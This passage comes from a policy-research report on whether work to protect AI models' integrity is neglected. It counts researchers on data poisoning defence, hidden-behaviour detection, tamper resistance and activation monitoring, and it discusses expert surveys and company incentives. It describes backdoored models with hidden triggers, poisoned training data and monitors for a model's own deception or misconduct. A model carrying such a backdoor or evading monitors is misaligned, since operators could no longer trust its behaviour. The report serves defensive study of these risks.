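| Data poisoning defence | Finding hidden behaviour | 5–20 | 3 |
| Harm reduction for open weights | Resisting modification | 10–100 | 5 |
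| Unlearning | Resisting modification | 10–50 | 18 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Monitoring activations | 10–50 | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts | Monitoring activations | 50–100 | 11 |
| Reverse engineering | None in particular | 100–200 | 33 |
| Filters and other safeguards around a model | None | More than 100 | 6 |
| Improving models by training on their outputs | None | More than 500 | 18 |

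The ranges are wide, but they still show that between five and 40 times as many people were trying to reverse-engineer models as were defending them against poisoned data. The review's page on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists another 30 to 60 people who were using simpler tools, such as probes and steering, on practical safety problems. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the rows can't be added up.

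The reviewers used only public information, and they say that they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. More importantly, Arb Research states that the review does not cover security, so the absence of an agenda for preventing theft or verifying weights does not show how many people work on these problems.

The counts here also depend on how the review labels papers. It lists three papers on backdoors, two of them co-authored by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, under corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction. Moving them to data poisoning defence would double that agenda's list from three papers to six.

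Funding is harder to measure than the number of people working on integrity. The review names funders, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic for data poisoning defence and the UK AI Security Institute for open-weight safeguards, but it gives hardly any amounts, so readers can't work out from it what share of safety funding goes to integrity.

### What experts thought $10 million could do

Whether more effort would help is a separate question, and one survey put it to researchers directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked them to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. (The lead author is Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also published Banerjee and Aarne's report. He is not the O'Brien behind *Deep Ignorance*.) Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

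- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The survey multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
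|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

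None of the top five areas is specifically about the inside of models, although agent monitoring and tests for deception can both use activations. Internal work is more prominent among the eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable at this scale. All eight belong either to understanding models in depth or to security engineering, such as access control, supply-chain integrity, confidential computing and managing the keys that protect weights.

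This result doesn't mean investment in the eight areas would be wasted. Some projects achieve little until they are nearly complete. If a secure accelerator costs $100 million to develop, the first $10 million may produce nothing usable, however valuable the finished chip would be. An area like this, rated 4.5 for importance and 2 for tractability, would score only 9. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes of two to five years for security infrastructure.

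The survey's evidence is thin. Its organisers invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in the areas concerned. Only 53 rated at least one area, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area. If one of the three people who gave the leading area 5 for importance had chosen 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and ranked third. Respondents also picked the categories they knew best, so areas were rated by people with a professional interest in them, and different people rated different areas. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable.

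The score also doesn't separately count how many people already work on an area, although asking about additional money partly captures this. The survey closed in March 2025, before most of the experiments on probes, secret loyalties and natural language autoencoders that this report describes.

### Work that the counts miss

A security researcher might object that counts of work on internal integrity find few specialists because they leave out security research. People have studied backdoors, hardware faults and code signing for years without calling this work AI safety, and they often publish at security conferences. None of Silva and Oduro's ten conferences is a security conference, and Arb Research's review leaves security out.

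This is a strong objection to the claim that few people work on integrity, but a weaker one to the claim that too little of the work reaches the models people use. Much of the research on fingerprints and bit flips concerns image classifiers or fairly small models. Signing has long been routine in software, yet the publishers of popular quantized models still don't record everything someone would need to check them. Changing that would take engineering work rather than more research on hash functions.

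The other large gap in the counts is unpublished work. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its training data, and Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly withhold research findings too. After adjusting for co-authors from other institutions, the researchers credit OpenAI with 64 generative AI papers and Anthropic with 62 over more than five years, which can't be a fair measure of everything the two companies did.

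Secrecy makes neglect hard to prove, but it isn't evidence that developers are doing the work. They routinely save the checkpoints and error measurements that would reveal crude tampering, and Banerjee says he wouldn't be surprised if some are moving too fast to look at them. That is a guess, but outsiders can't do much more than guess. Private work also helps only the company that does it, so a hospital that runs an open-weight model gains nothing from a scanner that a developer keeps to itself.

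Silva and Oduro's data ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover recent changes at the leading companies. During 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described activation monitors that they had built or put into use, and Anthropic's interpretability team made unspoken misbehaviour a priority. A claim that companies ignore the inside of their models would now be out of date. However, most of the monitors in use check for dangerous requests, and none of them would reveal that somebody had poisoned the training data with a trigger that never appears in ordinary traffic.

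### Incentives

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to pay for the work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a damaging backdoor turns up in a company's model, at a cost of $1 billion to the company and $50 billion to everyone else. A programme that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year to the company and $250 million to everyone else. If the programme costs $20 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it, even though the total benefit is almost 13 times the cost.

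Looking for a backdoor also carries a risk for the company. If it finds one, it may have to withdraw a model that customers were happy with and explain itself to regulators, which it may never have to do if it doesn't look.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some AI risks attract more work than others: regulation, companies' commercial interests, how easily people can identify the harm, the prospect of quick results, and industry's influence on academic research. They admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception, but the reasons apply well to integrity. Harmful answers are easy to recognize and collect into a benchmark, while nobody has a comparable collection of real backdoors from leading models. University researchers can't look for these backdoors in closed weights.

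Activation monitoring probably spread faster than the other internal tasks because it benefits companies commercially. It protects against misuse that would embarrass them, and at Anthropic it also made classifiers cheaper to run. Checking training data for poison has no such benefit.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the US government to step in. They propose that intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure, that private specialists try to poison the companies' models, and that NIST write voluntary security frameworks. They also want a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and new government research programmes, for which they request three programme managers. Most of these measures would cost little compared with a secure data centre.

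### A verdict for each task

RAND's framework and the SL5 draft both address theft prevention, so it is not being overlooked. It needs equipment and money more than ideas, and the expert survey suggests that small grants won't meet that need. The case for more investment is good, but it should not rest on the claim that nobody is paying attention.

Weight verification is neglected more in practice than in research. The basic methods are old and reliable, and some of the remaining fixes, such as the compiler setting that Liu and Tsai recommend, require very few resources. There is direct evidence that people don't verify the weights of open models, but no public evidence on whether the leading companies verify weights on their own servers.

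The claim of neglect is most convincing for hidden behaviour. Arb Research could find only five to 20 people working on defences against poisoned data, and the narrow count of papers is tiny even if it misses some. Nobody has published some of the obvious experiments, such as trying white-box methods on Lamerton and Roger's models. Banerjee suggests that developers could run all their stored training data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would expose a backdoor together with its trigger. They would need to prove that nobody has altered the data, and the process would be expensive. Reading the data once takes about a third of the computing that training on it took, and having the model write answers would add to that. Forethought lists further research directions in what it calls a rough note. The main uncertainty is how important the problem is, since broad loyalties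 remain hypothetical.

Researchers who already study the inside of models could do much of the work needed. If one in 20 interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's data had been about finding planted behaviour, the narrow count would have more than doubled.

Making safeguards resist modification is a small field, and how much it will help is uncertain. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls better tamper-resistant fine-tuning a major frontier for future progress, while *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether such safeguards are a sound way to prevent biological catastrophes. Past results give little reason to expect that more of the same work on refusals would help. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training looks more promising, but it has not been tested on a large, capable model, and more funding could pay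 for that test.

Monitoring activations is no longer neglected, at least for misuse. Companies have commercial reasons to continue, and between 50 and 100 people were already working on closely related methods in 2025. Monitoring for a model's own misconduct is less mature, though the largest study of it appeared in October 2026 and more work is likely to follow. Independent testing is scarcer because outsiders rarely get access to activations. Almost everything known about how well these monitors work on the leading closed models therefore comes from the companies that built them.
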